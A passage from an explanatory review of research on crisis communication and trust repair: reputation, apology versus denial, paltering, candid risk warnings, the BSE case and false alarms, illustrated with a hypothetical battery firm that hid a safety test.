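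The kind of past crisis also matters. In an experiment reported in *Examining the Effect of Crisis History and Crisis Communication Strategies*, Huang found that 160 students rated an organization lower when its earlier crisis was similar to the current one than when it was different. This fits attribution theory, because a repeated problem suggests a lasting cause inside the organization.

Hua, Wu and Niu (2026), in *No organization is an island*, studied firms that get drawn into somebody else's crisis, as the battery firm might if a rival's packs caught fire. Among their 422 participants, crises further in the past led to less blame and less negative emotion, and so to a better reputation. However, a history of similar crises could help a firm when people spread the blame across the industry. The firm is in a different position here than in Huang's study, which this result seems to contradict.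 An earlier fire at the firm is evidence against it when its own battery burns, but when a rival's battery burns, that earlier fire may be a sign that the whole industry has the problem, much as in Lee and Kim's experiment.

In most of these studies, participants learn about a firm's past crises just before they read about the current one. Outside the laboratory, people may have forgotten a firm's last recall or never heard of it. The experiments therefore probably overstate the harm from obscure past incidents, unless a journalist brings those incidents up again. Eaddy, in *Unearthing the Facets of Crisis History in Crisis Communication*, argues that researchers have treated crisis history as if it had only one dimension and proposes a scale to measure how salient a past crisis is to people.

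### Whether a good name is a shield

Managers often talk about reputation as money in the bank for a crisis. A good reputation could help a firm by giving it a higher starting point or by also reducing the damage. Suppose people rate a respected firm 8 out of 9 and an ordinary one 5. If both lose 3 points in the same crisis, the respected firm ends up ahead, with 5 points to the ordinary firm's 2, only because it started ahead. If its reputation also shielded it, which researchers call a halo effect, it would lose fewer points and end at perhaps 7. Researchers who collect ratings only after the crisis can easily mistake the first pattern for the second.

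Coombs and Holladay (2006) ran two studies, one about Disney and one about Walmart, to test whether a good reputation protects a company in a crisis (a halo effect). According to Page, the sample was 150 students, all of whom rated the company at least 4 out of 7 beforehand. Some read about an accident, others about a preventable crisis, and others about a crisis whose type was left unclear. A halo could lead people to give a company they like the benefit of the doubt and blame it less, or to blame it as much as anyone else would and still think well of it.

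Coombs and Holladay concluded that a halo existed and worked in the second way, but helped only companies with very favorable reputations. Page summarizes their results differently, reporting that goodwill kept blame from rising but did not consistently protect reputation. On either reading, being moderately well liked does not seem to offer much protection. Page also cites other experiments with mixed results. In some, prior reputation mattered more than how the organization responded, while in others it had little or no effect on blame.

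The evidence that a bad reputation makes things worse is more consistent. According to SCCT, an organization that has treated people badly gets more blame than one with a neutral or good reputation, and the theory groups those two together. This suggests that a firm gains more by improving a bad reputation to an ordinary one than by improving an ordinary one to a good one. Firms with bad reputations also had more to gain from confessing first in Fennis and Stroebe's experiments.

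A good reputation may also protect a company only once. The trade magazine Quirk's reports that, where recalls are uncommon, consumers blame a less popular company for a recall but treat a similar one by a well-liked company as a rare exception, and that they do so only the first time. If that is right, a concealed fault is especially dangerous to a respected firm, because documents that show repeated incidents make it hard to see the latest one as an exception.

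High expectations can also make the disappointment worse. In an online experiment with 306 consumers of tobacco, beer and functional soft drinks, people's attitudes and buying intentions were less negative after a crisis in the "sin industries" than after one in an ordinary industry, even though the sin industries had the lower reputation. A case study of Volkswagen's emissions scandal concluded that years of advertising "clean diesel" had intensified customers' shock and sense of betrayal.

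These findings are compatible if the effect of a good reputation depends on what the firm is known for. Customers who like the battery firm for its cheap, quick deliveries may value those almost as much after a fire. But if the firm has spent years advertising the safest battery on the market, a hidden overheating test contradicts what customers trusted it for. The experiments don't test this explanation directly. *Well Known or Well Liked?*, a study of firms' value at the onset of a crisis, notes that little empirical work has tested the combined effect of blame and reputation.

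### How well the theory has held up

*Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) pooled 35 investigations from 24 studies published between 1990 and early 2015. Organizations that were blamed more for a crisis tended to have worse reputations, with an average correlation of −0.54. Using the response recommended by situational crisis communication theory (SCCT) was associated with a better reputation, but the correlation was weaker, at 0.23.

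For Funder and Ozer's 200 customers, a correlation of −0.54 between blame and reputation would mean that about 77 of the 100 who blame the firm least think well of it, compared with 23 of the 100 who blame it most. A correlation of 0.23 between giving the recommended response and reputation would mean that about 62 of 100 customers think well of a firm that gave that response, compared with 38 of 100 for a firm that gave the wrong one.

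The comparison somewhat understates the effect of responses relative to blame. Researchers randomly assign the response each participant reads, but participants usually report blame in the same questionnaire as their opinion of the firm. Somebody who already dislikes the firm may blame it more, so part of the 0.54 probably reflects the effect of reputation on blame. It still makes sense that what a firm did would matter more than how it phrased its statement afterwards.

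Ma and Zhan also found that the benefit of a matched response depended on the crisis group, the scenario, the participants and the measure of reputation. According to Page, the correlation was 0.31 on a scale that focuses on trust, with items such as "The company is basically honest", and 0.14 on measures of general attitude. Among people who were not students it was 0.11, with a margin of error from −0.01 to 0.24. Page concludes that the theory's predictions hold only for students. But that range runs from no effect to slightly more than the overall average, so it doesn't show that the advice fails with other people.

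Coombs replied in *Reflections on a meta-analysis* (2016), which treats the results as a guide to when the theory works and when there are better options. By Page's account, Coombs also conceded that the choice of response will never have a large effect. That is reasonable, but it makes SCCT more useful for predicting how much trouble a firm is in than for helping it recover.

Whether the recommended response works depends partly on whether people have a stake in the crisis. Page describes an experiment in which Claeys and Cauberghe (2014) told 274 Belgians about a company that had polluted drinking water. In one version, the pollution was in the Netherlands and the company also supplied Belgium. In the other, it was in India. The recommended response improved attitudes among people who felt involved, and when the company's message was factual. It made no difference when people felt uninvolved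 or the message was emotional. This suggests that a cyclist with a battery by the front door would pay more attention to what the firm says than a student reading about a stranger's battery.

Page's own experiment found an even smaller benefit from matching the response to the crisis. The 1,000 participants, recruited online, read about a fire at a fictional company. In one version, lightning had started the fire and a rumor blamed the company; in the other, the chief executive had started it to collect insurance money. The company then either denied responsibility or apologized. Choosing the response that SCCT recommends explained 0.5% of the variation in reputation.

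Whether the chief executive warned the staff about the fire explained almost 14% of the variation, more than 25 times as much as whether the company made the right or wrong public statement. In some versions the chief executive, among the first to learn of the fire, used the intercom to warn the staff and ask them to leave calmly. In the others the chief executive left without telling anybody. Page uses this to measure the effect of instructing information, but it also tests how people judge someone who knows about a danger and doesn't warn those exposed to it.

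In two earlier experiments that Page reviews, practical information also worked better than reputation management. Kim and Sung (2014) told 242 students about deadly food and found that instructing and adjusting information made the biggest difference. They found little support for the responses SCCT recommends. Park (2017) gave 301 members of a consumer panel a story about a clothing company whose leak had contaminated a water source. The company had a better reputation and more trust when it gave instructing and adjusting information than when it said nothing or only reminded people of its good works. Combining the information with those reminders also worked better than silence.

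Researchers still use SCCT widely. Jiang, Kamarudin and colleagues (2024), in *The Relationship Between Crisis Response Strategies and Behavioral Intentions*, reviewed 33 studies published from 2019 to 2024, and SCCT was by far the most common theory in them. The review found substantial support for a link between an organization's response and what people say they will do, such as buy from it or recommend it. Because the review sorts responses into themes, it doesn't change what we know about the size of the benefit. Hua and colleagues' 2026 experiment also largely supported the theory, though its clearest results concerned the firm's past.

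### What proof of prior knowledge changes

SCCT fairly clearly implies that when concealment comes to light, proof that managers knew of a danger and could have acted turns an apparent accident into a preventable crisis. This should increase blame, which is associated with a much worse reputation, and what the firm says afterwards is unlikely to recover much of the loss. The implication is strongest for a firm whose earlier accidents were also avoidable, because the proof also affects how people see its history.

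Blame may not explain all of the damage to a company's reputation. Page argues that people also have to find the act offensive, and tested this on 338 participants who read short accounts of companies, most of which had done something wrong to avoid a $500,000 cost. Blame alone explained about a quarter of the variation in reputation, while scales that combined blame with how offensive or virtuous people found the company explained almost three-quarters. Some of that improvement comes from overlap between the measures, since asking whether a company "was cruel" is close to asking what people think of it. But delaying a recall to save money is the kind of act Page has in mind, and customers could well resent it more than an equally avoidable mistake.

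None of these experiments tests the effect of prior knowledge by itself. Page's comes close, but its chief executive set a building on fire, which is much more than failing to pass on a warning. Kim and Sung compared outside tampering with unsanitary conditions at the company, which changes the cause of the harm as well as the company's responsibility for it. Page also describes an experiment by Fuoli and colleagues (2017), who told 282 students in Sweden about a company accused of bribery and varied how strong the evidence was. Denial did at least as well as apology even against strong evidence, which fits poorly with SCCT. But the students were judging whether the company had paid bribes at all, whereas the battery firm's customers already know about the fire and want to know what its managers knew beforehand.

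A direct test would keep the fire, the injuries and the firm's statement the same, and change only the date of the laboratory report. In one version the firm would find the fault a week after the fire, and in the other six months before it. It would also be useful to test a third version, in which a careless worker caused the fault and managers knew nothing. SCCT puts this firm in the same preventable group as the firm that hid its test, but customers have reason to doubt the careless firm's competence and the other firm's honesty.

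## Why discovered deception is harder to repair than failure

Researchers distinguish competence violations, which are careless mistakes such as a worker assembling battery packs badly, from integrity violations, which are deliberate dishonesty such as a firm hiding its own test results. Trust is usually harder to repair after an integrity violation, largely because people conclude more from one dishonest act than from one mistake.

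### Why one lie counts for more than one mistake

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, explain this with a theory from Reeder and Brewer (1979). People assume that skilled workers sometimes do badly, because they are tired or not trying, but that unskilled workers can't do well. A success is therefore good evidence of skill, while a failure is weak evidence against it. People also assume that a cheat will behave honestly when it pays or when somebody is watching, but that an honest person won't cheat. One dishonest act is therefore strong evidence of dishonesty, while an honest act is weak evidence of honesty. In Kim and colleagues' examples, a baseball player who hits one home run is still seen as a home-run hitter after striking out, and an employee who embezzles once is seen as an embezzler for years.

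Suppose, to use invented numbers, that customers start out 90% sure that the battery firm is competent. They think a competent firm has a 20% chance of shipping a faulty batch in any year, and an incompetent firm a 60% chance. A faulty batch multiplies the odds that the firm is competent by 20/60, from 9 to 1 down to 3 to 1, so their confidence falls to 75%. Two faultless years bring it back above 90%.

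Now suppose they are also 90% sure the firm is honest, and think an honest firm would hide a known fault 2% of the time and a dishonest one 60% of the time. When a hidden fault comes out, their confidence in the firm's honesty falls to 23%. They expect even a dishonest firm to report 90% of its faults while everyone is watching, compared with 98% for an honest firm, so each truthful report barely raises their confidence. The firm needs 40 such reports to bring it back to 90%. It could recover faster by disclosing something a dishonest firm would still have hidden, such as a fault nobody was looking for.

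### Apologizing, denying and getting caught

Kim and colleagues asked students to act as a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a videotaped interview in which the recruiter mentioned that the applicant had been accused in her last job of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version she was accused of misunderstanding the tax rules, and in the other of understating the gains on purpose. In a pilot study with 71 students, average willingness to hire her fell from 5.3 to 3.3 on a seven-point scale after the accusation of ignorance, and from 4.8 to 2.0 after the accusation of dishonesty. The students gave these ratings before she had replied.

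In the main experiments, the job candidate either admitted the error, apologized and said it would not happen again, or she denied it and blamed office politics. The 200 participants in the first experiment never learned whether the accusation was true. The 444 in the second then read a ruling by the state accountancy board that found her guilty or cleared her. The table shows how willing participants in both experiments were to hire her.

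| Accusation and reply | No ruling | Board finds her guilty | Board clears her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, apologizes | 4.56 | 4.21 | 5.20 |
| Ignorance, denies it | 4.22 | 2.85 | 5.31 |
| Dishonesty, apologizes | 3.57 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Dishonesty, denies it | 4.45 | 2.82 | 5.67 |

When she was accused of dishonesty and no ruling followed, a denial worked better than an apology. The denial left room for doubt, whereas the apology confirmed that she had cheated, and people have little trust in a confessed cheat's promise to reform. Ratings of her integrity differed even more, averaging 4.39 after a denial and 2.73 after an apology. When she was accused of not knowing the tax rules, an apology worked slightly better, presumably because people believe the rules can be learned.

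This may explain why denial did at least as well as apology in the bribery experiment by Fuoli and colleagues. Bribery is a failure of integrity, and apologizing for it confirms guilt.

Denial no longer helped once the applicant was ruled guilty. Participants were then much less willing to hire her if she had denied the accusation, whether she had made a mistake or cheated. Lying about a mistake also turned a competence violation into an integrity violation. Her integrity rating averaged 4.60 if she had admitted the mistake and 2.62 if she had denied it, almost the same as the 2.63 she got for cheating on purpose and admitting it. The battery firm also risks its reputation for honesty if it denies an honest manufacturing fault.

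Once the board had ruled that an applicant had cheated, her integrity rating was about the same whether she had falsely denied it (2.72) or apologized (2.63), probably because it had little further to fall. Kim and colleagues worry that this gives guilty people a reason to lie. The hiring scores give them less reason. Compared with apologizing, denying dishonesty raised the applicant's score by 0.88 points if no ruling came and lowered it by 1.25 if the board found her guilty. By these numbers, a guilty applicant would do better to apologize if the chance of proof is above about 41%, though this is a rough figure because the scores with and without a ruling come from different groups of students. An applicant who had made a mistake did better by apologizing, with or without a ruling.

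Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) argue in *Silence Speaks Volumes* that refusing to confirm or deny an accusation combines the drawbacks of admitting and denying it, because the accused neither disputes their guilt nor promises to improve. Two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, supported this.

Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi summarize research on organizations that also finds that integrity violations damage trust more than competence violations do, and that apologies repair less of the damage. Less is known about long relationships. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Bottom and others (2002) in which admitting fault restored cooperation better than denial after short interactions, but denial could work better after longer ones. Most of a battery firm's customers know it only slightly, so they are probably more like the students than like long-term business partners.

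### Whether good conduct restores trust

Kim and colleagues' participants judged the applicant once, within minutes. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) followed trust over seven rounds of a game played for real money. In each round, a student received $6 and could keep it or pass it to an anonymous partner. If the student passed it, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. Students could also split the $6 evenly, but few did.

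The 262 students did not know that the partner was fictitious and followed a script. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that. Students saw each decision even if they had kept their money. Half the students received handwritten notes before the first two rounds, in which the partner falsely promised to return $12. All the students therefore saw the same selfish behavior, whether or not the partner had lied to them about it.

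The table shows what the partner would have earned per round, on average, given how often the students passed their money.

| | Rounds 1–2 | Rounds 3–6 | Long run (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner took the money without lying | $8.53 | $6.48 | $8.01 |
| Partner took the money and lied | $12.10 | $3.95 | $5.49 |

Lying at first earned the partner about $3.57 more per round, but then cost about $2.53 per round in the honest rounds that followed. By the third honest round, the losses exceeded the gains. Among students who received no further messages, Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that the share who passed their money would eventually settle 37 percentage points lower if the partner had lied.

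Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers. That is a strong claim to base on so few honest rounds. The long-run figure is a projection with a wide margin of error, and a much longer run of good behavior might have closed the gap. Some of the gap may also come from losing money rather than from the lies, because deceived students passed their money more often in the first two rounds and so more of them lost it.

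Before the third round, each student received an apology, a promise that the partner would return $9 every time, both, or neither. The promise increased the share who passed their money in that round by 58 percentage points when the partner had not lied earlier, but by only about 7 points when the partner had. It made no lasting difference in either case, because students eventually learned what to expect from the partner's behavior. But their final ratings, which averaged their answers about trust, integrity, honesty and reliability on a seven-point scale, still reflected the early lies. A partner who had lied and then kept a promise for five rounds scored 2.65, compared with 3.48 for one who had taken the money without lying and had never promised anything.

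The apology in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment had no reliable effect, with or without earlier lies. However, the partner only admitted to having "really screwed up", and didn't explain, offer compensation or mention the lies. The apology in Kim and colleagues' experiments included a promise, which may be why it did more. *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust* (Tomlinson, 2012) found in a later trust game that the effect of an apology depended on whether a promise came with it. Schweitzer and colleagues had found no clear sign of this, so the value of combining the two is still uncertain.

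A real firm would probably find recovery harder than the partner did. The students kept watching the partner even when they refused to pass any money, but a cyclist who has switched brands won't notice that the battery firm now publishes its test results. However, a firm can do things that a person can't, such as dismissing the managers who hid the report and letting outsiders inspect its laboratory. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether steps like these repair trust better than words. Replacing the managers gives customers a reason to think that the old evidence of dishonesty no longer applies, so they may not need to see the 40 truthful reports from the earlier example first.

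### Silence and misleading truths

Companies can mislead people by omission as well as by lying, and how people react to an omission depends on whether they notice it. John, Barasz and Norton (2016), in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, ran seven experiments on people who decline to answer personal questions. In one, participants chose between two job candidates who had been asked for their worst exam grade. One admitted to an F and the other declined to answer. According to PBS, participants picked the candidate with the F 89% of the time, although the other candidate's grade could not have been lower.

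Leslie John told the Harvard Gazette in *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016) that assuming the worst about a missing answer does not explain why people distrust those who don't answer. Participants guessed that the silent candidate's worst score was higher than the other candidate's, but trusted the silent candidate less. People even thought worse of those who withheld something flattering, such as having donated blood. In another experiment, players with real money at stake handed less of it to partners who had declined to answer questions.

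The penalty applies when somebody visibly avoids a question. John said that a job applicant whom nobody asks about drugs does better, at least in the short run, by not raising the subject, because the interviewer won't notice the omission. The battery firm is in that position until a reporter asks about overheating. These experiments don't show how people react when they discover much later that a firm had kept quiet about a danger. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which people generally judged omissions less harshly than active lies, so they may be more lenient toward a firm that said nothing than toward one that denied the fault. But the omissions in that research didn't necessarily leave anyone in danger.

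Rogers and colleagues study paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. If a reporter asks a firm whether its battery packs ever overheat and it answers that every pack passes all legally required safety tests, the firm is paltering.

In one of their experiments, 80 students each negotiated face to face to sell land to a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial use than for housing. When the seller asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer admitted they were commercial, lied that the land was for housing, or said truthfully that the company had only ever developed housing. On average, sellers who heard the misleading truth would accept $46.5 million, close to the $45.2 million they would accept after a lie and well below the $53.6 million after an honest answer.

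After the sellers learned what the buyer had really planned, they rated the honest buyer's honesty at 6.0 out of 7, the palterer's at 3.0 and the liar's at 2.3. In an online version with 155 people, the trust ratings were 3.5, 2.5 and 2.2, respectively. Rogers and colleagues conclude that people judge exposed palterers much as they judge liars, since neither gap between the two was statistically significant. But the palterer did slightly better both times, and the experiments were too small to rule out a modest difference. On average, paltering lowered ratings by about three-quarters to four-fifths as much as lying did. An independent replication would be useful, especially because Harvard found that one of the paper's five authors, Francesca Gino, had committed misconduct in other research, which she denies.

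Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, may look worse when it answers a direct question. People who imagined misleading a car buyer this way rated their own ethics at 2.7 out of 7 if the buyer had asked about the engine, and at 3.4 if they had volunteered the misleading facts. They were judging themselves, however, and buyers might rate the same behavior differently.

Palterers seem to judge themselves too kindly. In 98 online negotiations, buyers whom researchers had told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers rated it at 2.8 once they knew the truth. Among 184 managers on a negotiation course, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they told outright lies. People also misjudge how others will react to a confession. McCombs School of Business' *The (Wrong) Reason We Keep Secrets* describes 12 experiments in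 which people who revealed a negative secret expected a harsher judgment than they got. The battery firm's managers could make both errors, overestimating how badly customers would take the test results and thinking that "passes all required tests" is an honest answer.

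## Candid warnings compared with reassurance about uncertain risks

Unlike a confession, a warning concerns something that may never happen, so a speaker can lose trust by warning of a danger that never arrives as well as by keeping quiet about one that does. If the battery firm's test suggests that packs could catch fire in ordinary use, but none has, the firm can warn its customers, reassure them vaguely or announce that the packs are safe. Much of the best evidence on this choice comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when health authorities had to recommend new vaccines before they knew exactly how well the vaccines worked.

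### Trusting the speaker and refusing the product

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) reported experiments on more than 13,000 people from representative samples of Americans and Danes, with predictions registered beforehand. Participants read openly negative, vague or openly positive messages about a hypothetical vaccine. According to Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, the openly negative messages said, for example, that the vaccine was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine, while the vague ones called it "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable".

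Openly disclosing bad news about the vaccine made people less willing to take it, but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't increase willingness, and it led to less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. Stedtnitz and colleagues note that open disclosure reduced willingness only slightly more than vague reassurance did.

Trust and willingness can move in opposite directions because trust is a judgment about the source of a warning, while willingness is about using the product. Someone who reads that a vaccine is less safe than a flu shot learns about the risk and also sees that the authority was willing to admit it. The added trust may even make the warning more persuasive. Similarly, a cyclist might admire the battery firm for its warning and still decide not to use the battery.

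In *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen told Aarhus University that this kind of hesitancy is "reason-based", so authorities can still explain why the vaccine is worth taking. A firm can make the same kind of argument only if its product is worth using despite its risks.

In these experiments, vagueness hurt the authorities immediately, without anyone exposing what they had left out. That gives a speaker a reason to be candid even if the truth would never come out, but only if readers would notice the vagueness. A firm that lied confidently and in detail would sound like the authorities that openly gave good news, and Aarhus University reports that such news increased support for the vaccine. The experiments therefore don't show that a convincing lie harms the liar before people discover it.

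*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* adds some non-experimental evidence, from a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those felt that key information was missing. But people don't always know why they hold an opinion, and those who already distrusted vaccines may have found the communication a convenient explanation.

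### Numbers and vague words

A speaker who is unsure how large a danger is can give a range or say that the figure is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in four online experiments with 4,249 participants. In one text, an official report estimated that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Some participants also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the average effect across the four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving the figure alone.

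| | Adding a range | Adding a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Unlike a verbal caveat, a range shows readers how wrong the figure might be. Readers trusted the number slightly less when they saw a range, which is reasonable because they had just learned that it was less exact than it looked. The range had no reliable effect on their trust in the source. Even on immigration, a divisive subject in Britain, people's existing attitudes didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

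The researchers then tested ranges on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions about it. Readers who saw that unemployment was between 3.7% and 4.1% thought the figure slightly less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much. Adding only the word "estimated" made no clear difference, probably because readers hardly noticed it.

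*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% had no significant effect on trust in the people behind the figure, and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, with 2,309 British adults, neither kind of uncertainty affected trust in the source, whether the figure described last week's deaths or predicted next week's. But the paper also cites an earlier study in which people who saw a range of predicted COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than those who saw a single number.

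Kerr and colleagues never found that admitting uncertainty increased trust, which seems to contradict Petersen and colleagues. The results probably differ because Petersen and colleagues compared candor with vague reassurance, while Kerr and colleagues compared it with a clear, precise number. Vague wording did badly in both. On this evidence, the battery firm would lose little trust by announcing that between two and five packs in every thousand may overheat, but would lose more by saying that some packs might. However, the statisticians in these experiments weren't describing faults in their own products, and customers may be less forgiving of a firm that is.

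Admitting uncertainty can also mislead people when the evidence is strong. In November 2025, under pressure from the Trump administration, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The new version stressed that science could not rule out a link, although the scientific consensus is that there is none. Robert Böhm and colleagues (2026) showed different versions of the page to 2,989 American adults, in an experiment described in the University of Vienna's *Communication from the US health authority CDC fuels scepticism about vaccines*. The new version reduced trust in the CDC and willingness to get vaccinated. A firm that hints at dangers its own evidence doesn't support isn't being candid, and this result suggests that it might not gain trust either.

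### When a reassurance proves wrong

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) gave participants later evidence about whether the speaker had been right, which the experiments on ranges had not done. They asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. The other half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise figure and that restrictions might end. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40%.

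The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. After the correction, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident version. The resulting gap was about a third of a standard deviation (r ≈ 0.17), which is close to the advantage of confessing a fault before somebody else reveals it.

The cautious representative was wrong too, since 40% lies outside the range of 50% to 70%. People may have been more forgiving because the representative had admitted that the data were limited. We can't be sure, because the two announcements also contained different promises about restrictions.

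Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a cleaner test on 2,165 people in Britain in December 2020. Everyone saw the same initial estimate of a vaccine's effectiveness or safety, and some also saw a range around it. Seeing the range did not make people less willing to take the vaccine. Everyone then read an updated estimate at the bad end of the range. In the safety version, the estimated risk of serious side effects rose from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000.

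When the vaccine turned out to be less effective than estimated, people who had seen the range remained more willing to take it than those who had seen only the single figure, and were more likely to say it was as effective as they had expected. The results for safety were in the same direction but not quite statistically significant, which matters because the battery firm's problem is about safety. The experiment didn't measure whether people still trusted the manufacturer.

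Participants in both experiments could assume that the speaker had made an honest mistake, so the results don't show how people react to deliberate deception.

### Mad cow disease in Britain

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread among British cattle through infected feed. On March 20, 1996, the government announced that it had probably infected humans, causing a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. According to The Telegraph, about 80 people had probably died of the new variant by October 2000, when a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips published its findings.

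Officials had known that beef might kill people, though not that it was already doing so. Soon after scientists identified the disease, officials kept it from the public for the first half of 1987, which the inquiry said they should not have done. The Independent reported that a government scientist quickly traced the infection to feed but wrongly concluded that it had come from scrapie, a sheep disease. That conclusion was reassuring because people don't seem to catch scrapie. Many officials could see the possible danger to humans, but the inquiry found that "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen". It also found that advisers had repeatedly watered down their risk assessments to avoid alarming people.

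Ministers and officials repeatedly told the public that beef was safe without explaining that BSE might pass to humans (The Irish Times, *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers*). Stephen Dorrell, a former health secretary, later told the BBC it had been a mistake to say there was "no conceivable risk from beef" (BBC, *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE*, 2000). The BSE inquiry concluded that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote and was preoccupied with preventing an overreaction.

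The case therefore combines all three kinds of behavior that the battery example separates. Officials concealed the disease in 1987, advisers later played down the risk, and much of the reassurance was sincere. The public still felt betrayed. The inquiry called confidence in government statements about risk "a further casualty of BSE", in a passage that a minister read to Parliament (Hansard, 2000). Four months later, a member of Parliament said that farmers and victims' families felt bitterly betrayed because nobody who had been in office had apologized or explained (Hansard, 2001).

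It is much harder to say how far trust fell and why. The inquiry's verdict is a judgment without a figure. Surveys from before and after March 1996 could show whether trust changed, but not whether the earlier reassurance caused the change, because people learned at the same moment that beef might have infected them and that ministers had been wrong to call it safe. A government that had warned the public since 1987 would still have had to announce the first deaths, and might have lost trust as a result. Trust in government also rises and falls for unrelated reasons.

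The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. Earlier openness might have hurt farmers, but it could well have done less damage to trust in the long run. The experiment by Batteux and colleagues supports that view, but nobody can observe what would have happened in Britain if ministers had spoken up.

### When the danger doesn't arrive

If BSE had never infected anyone, a minister who warned the public in 1987 might have looked alarmist. False alarms may also teach people to ignore later warnings, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Tornado warnings are a good test of this, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms and the proportion varies from place to place.

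*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes from 1986 onward killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms, as one would expect if residents there had stopped taking shelter. But *Cry Wolf Effect*, which reports four surveys with 4,162 participants in the southeastern United States, found that residents of counties with more false alarms were not reliably less likely to say they took protective action. Their impressions of how often local warnings were wrong also had little relation to the actual record.

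Casualty figures reflect what people did, but areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for other reasons. Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people's own accounts. Both results could be correct if false alarms matter mainly when people notice them. Someone who hears that a tornado touched down ten miles away may not consider the warning false. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that warnings for hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time, and that openness from agencies can reduce skepticism.

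One way to be open is to state the probability. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes research by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, who found that people were more likely to trust and follow winter weather warnings that included a probability. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of icy roads, rather than simply saying the roads will be icy, hasn't made a mistake if they stay dry.

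How much a quiet year should count against a warning depends on how likely the danger was supposed to be. Suppose customers are initially 50% confident that the battery firm's warning is right, and otherwise think there is no danger at all. If the firm warned of a 30% chance of a fire each year, five years without one should reduce their confidence to about 14%. If it warned of a 1% chance, their confidence should fall only to about 49%. But customers who remember only that the firm warned of fires may decide after five quiet years that it was wrong. Quiet years are weak evidence for or against a warning of a rare disaster, and this problem also affects warnings of catastrophe from AI.

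### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. In his research on nuclear power, people reported that bad events would affect their trust much more than good ones would. Slovic suggested that bad events are easier to see, get more news coverage and seem more credible.

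Later studies partly support him. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys about the nuclear industry and the food supply. The effect of news depended on both whether it was good or bad and how much people already trusted the industry. Existing trust or distrust can therefore survive some news that contradicts it.

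Part of the asymmetry may come from the events themselves. An accident at a nuclear plant is bigger news than a year without one, so it would probably change trust more. The asymmetry should also be stronger for honesty than for competence, if people learn more about a speaker from one dishonest act than from one mistake. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, note that people tend to trust those they see as knowledgeable, similar to themselves and honest. Trust should therefore recover more easily after a false alarm, which mainly gives people reason to doubt the speaker's knowledge, than after a hidden danger comes to light, which gives them reason to doubt the speaker's honesty. A direct test would have the same speaker issue a false alarm in one version and hide a real danger in the other, then measure trust over several later warnings.

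## How well vignette experiments predict real reactions

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who read about a stranger's conduct and rated it within minutes. Customers may react differently to a real scandal, for some reasons that would make their reactions stronger and others that would make them weaker.

### What a vignette leaves out

Page's experiment on the office fire is fairly typical. Page adapted the story from a real newspaper article but invented the company, "Megalane", so that a real company's past crises and reputation couldn't affect the answers. Page recruited 1,277 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept 1,000 after dropping those who didn't finish or who failed attention checks.

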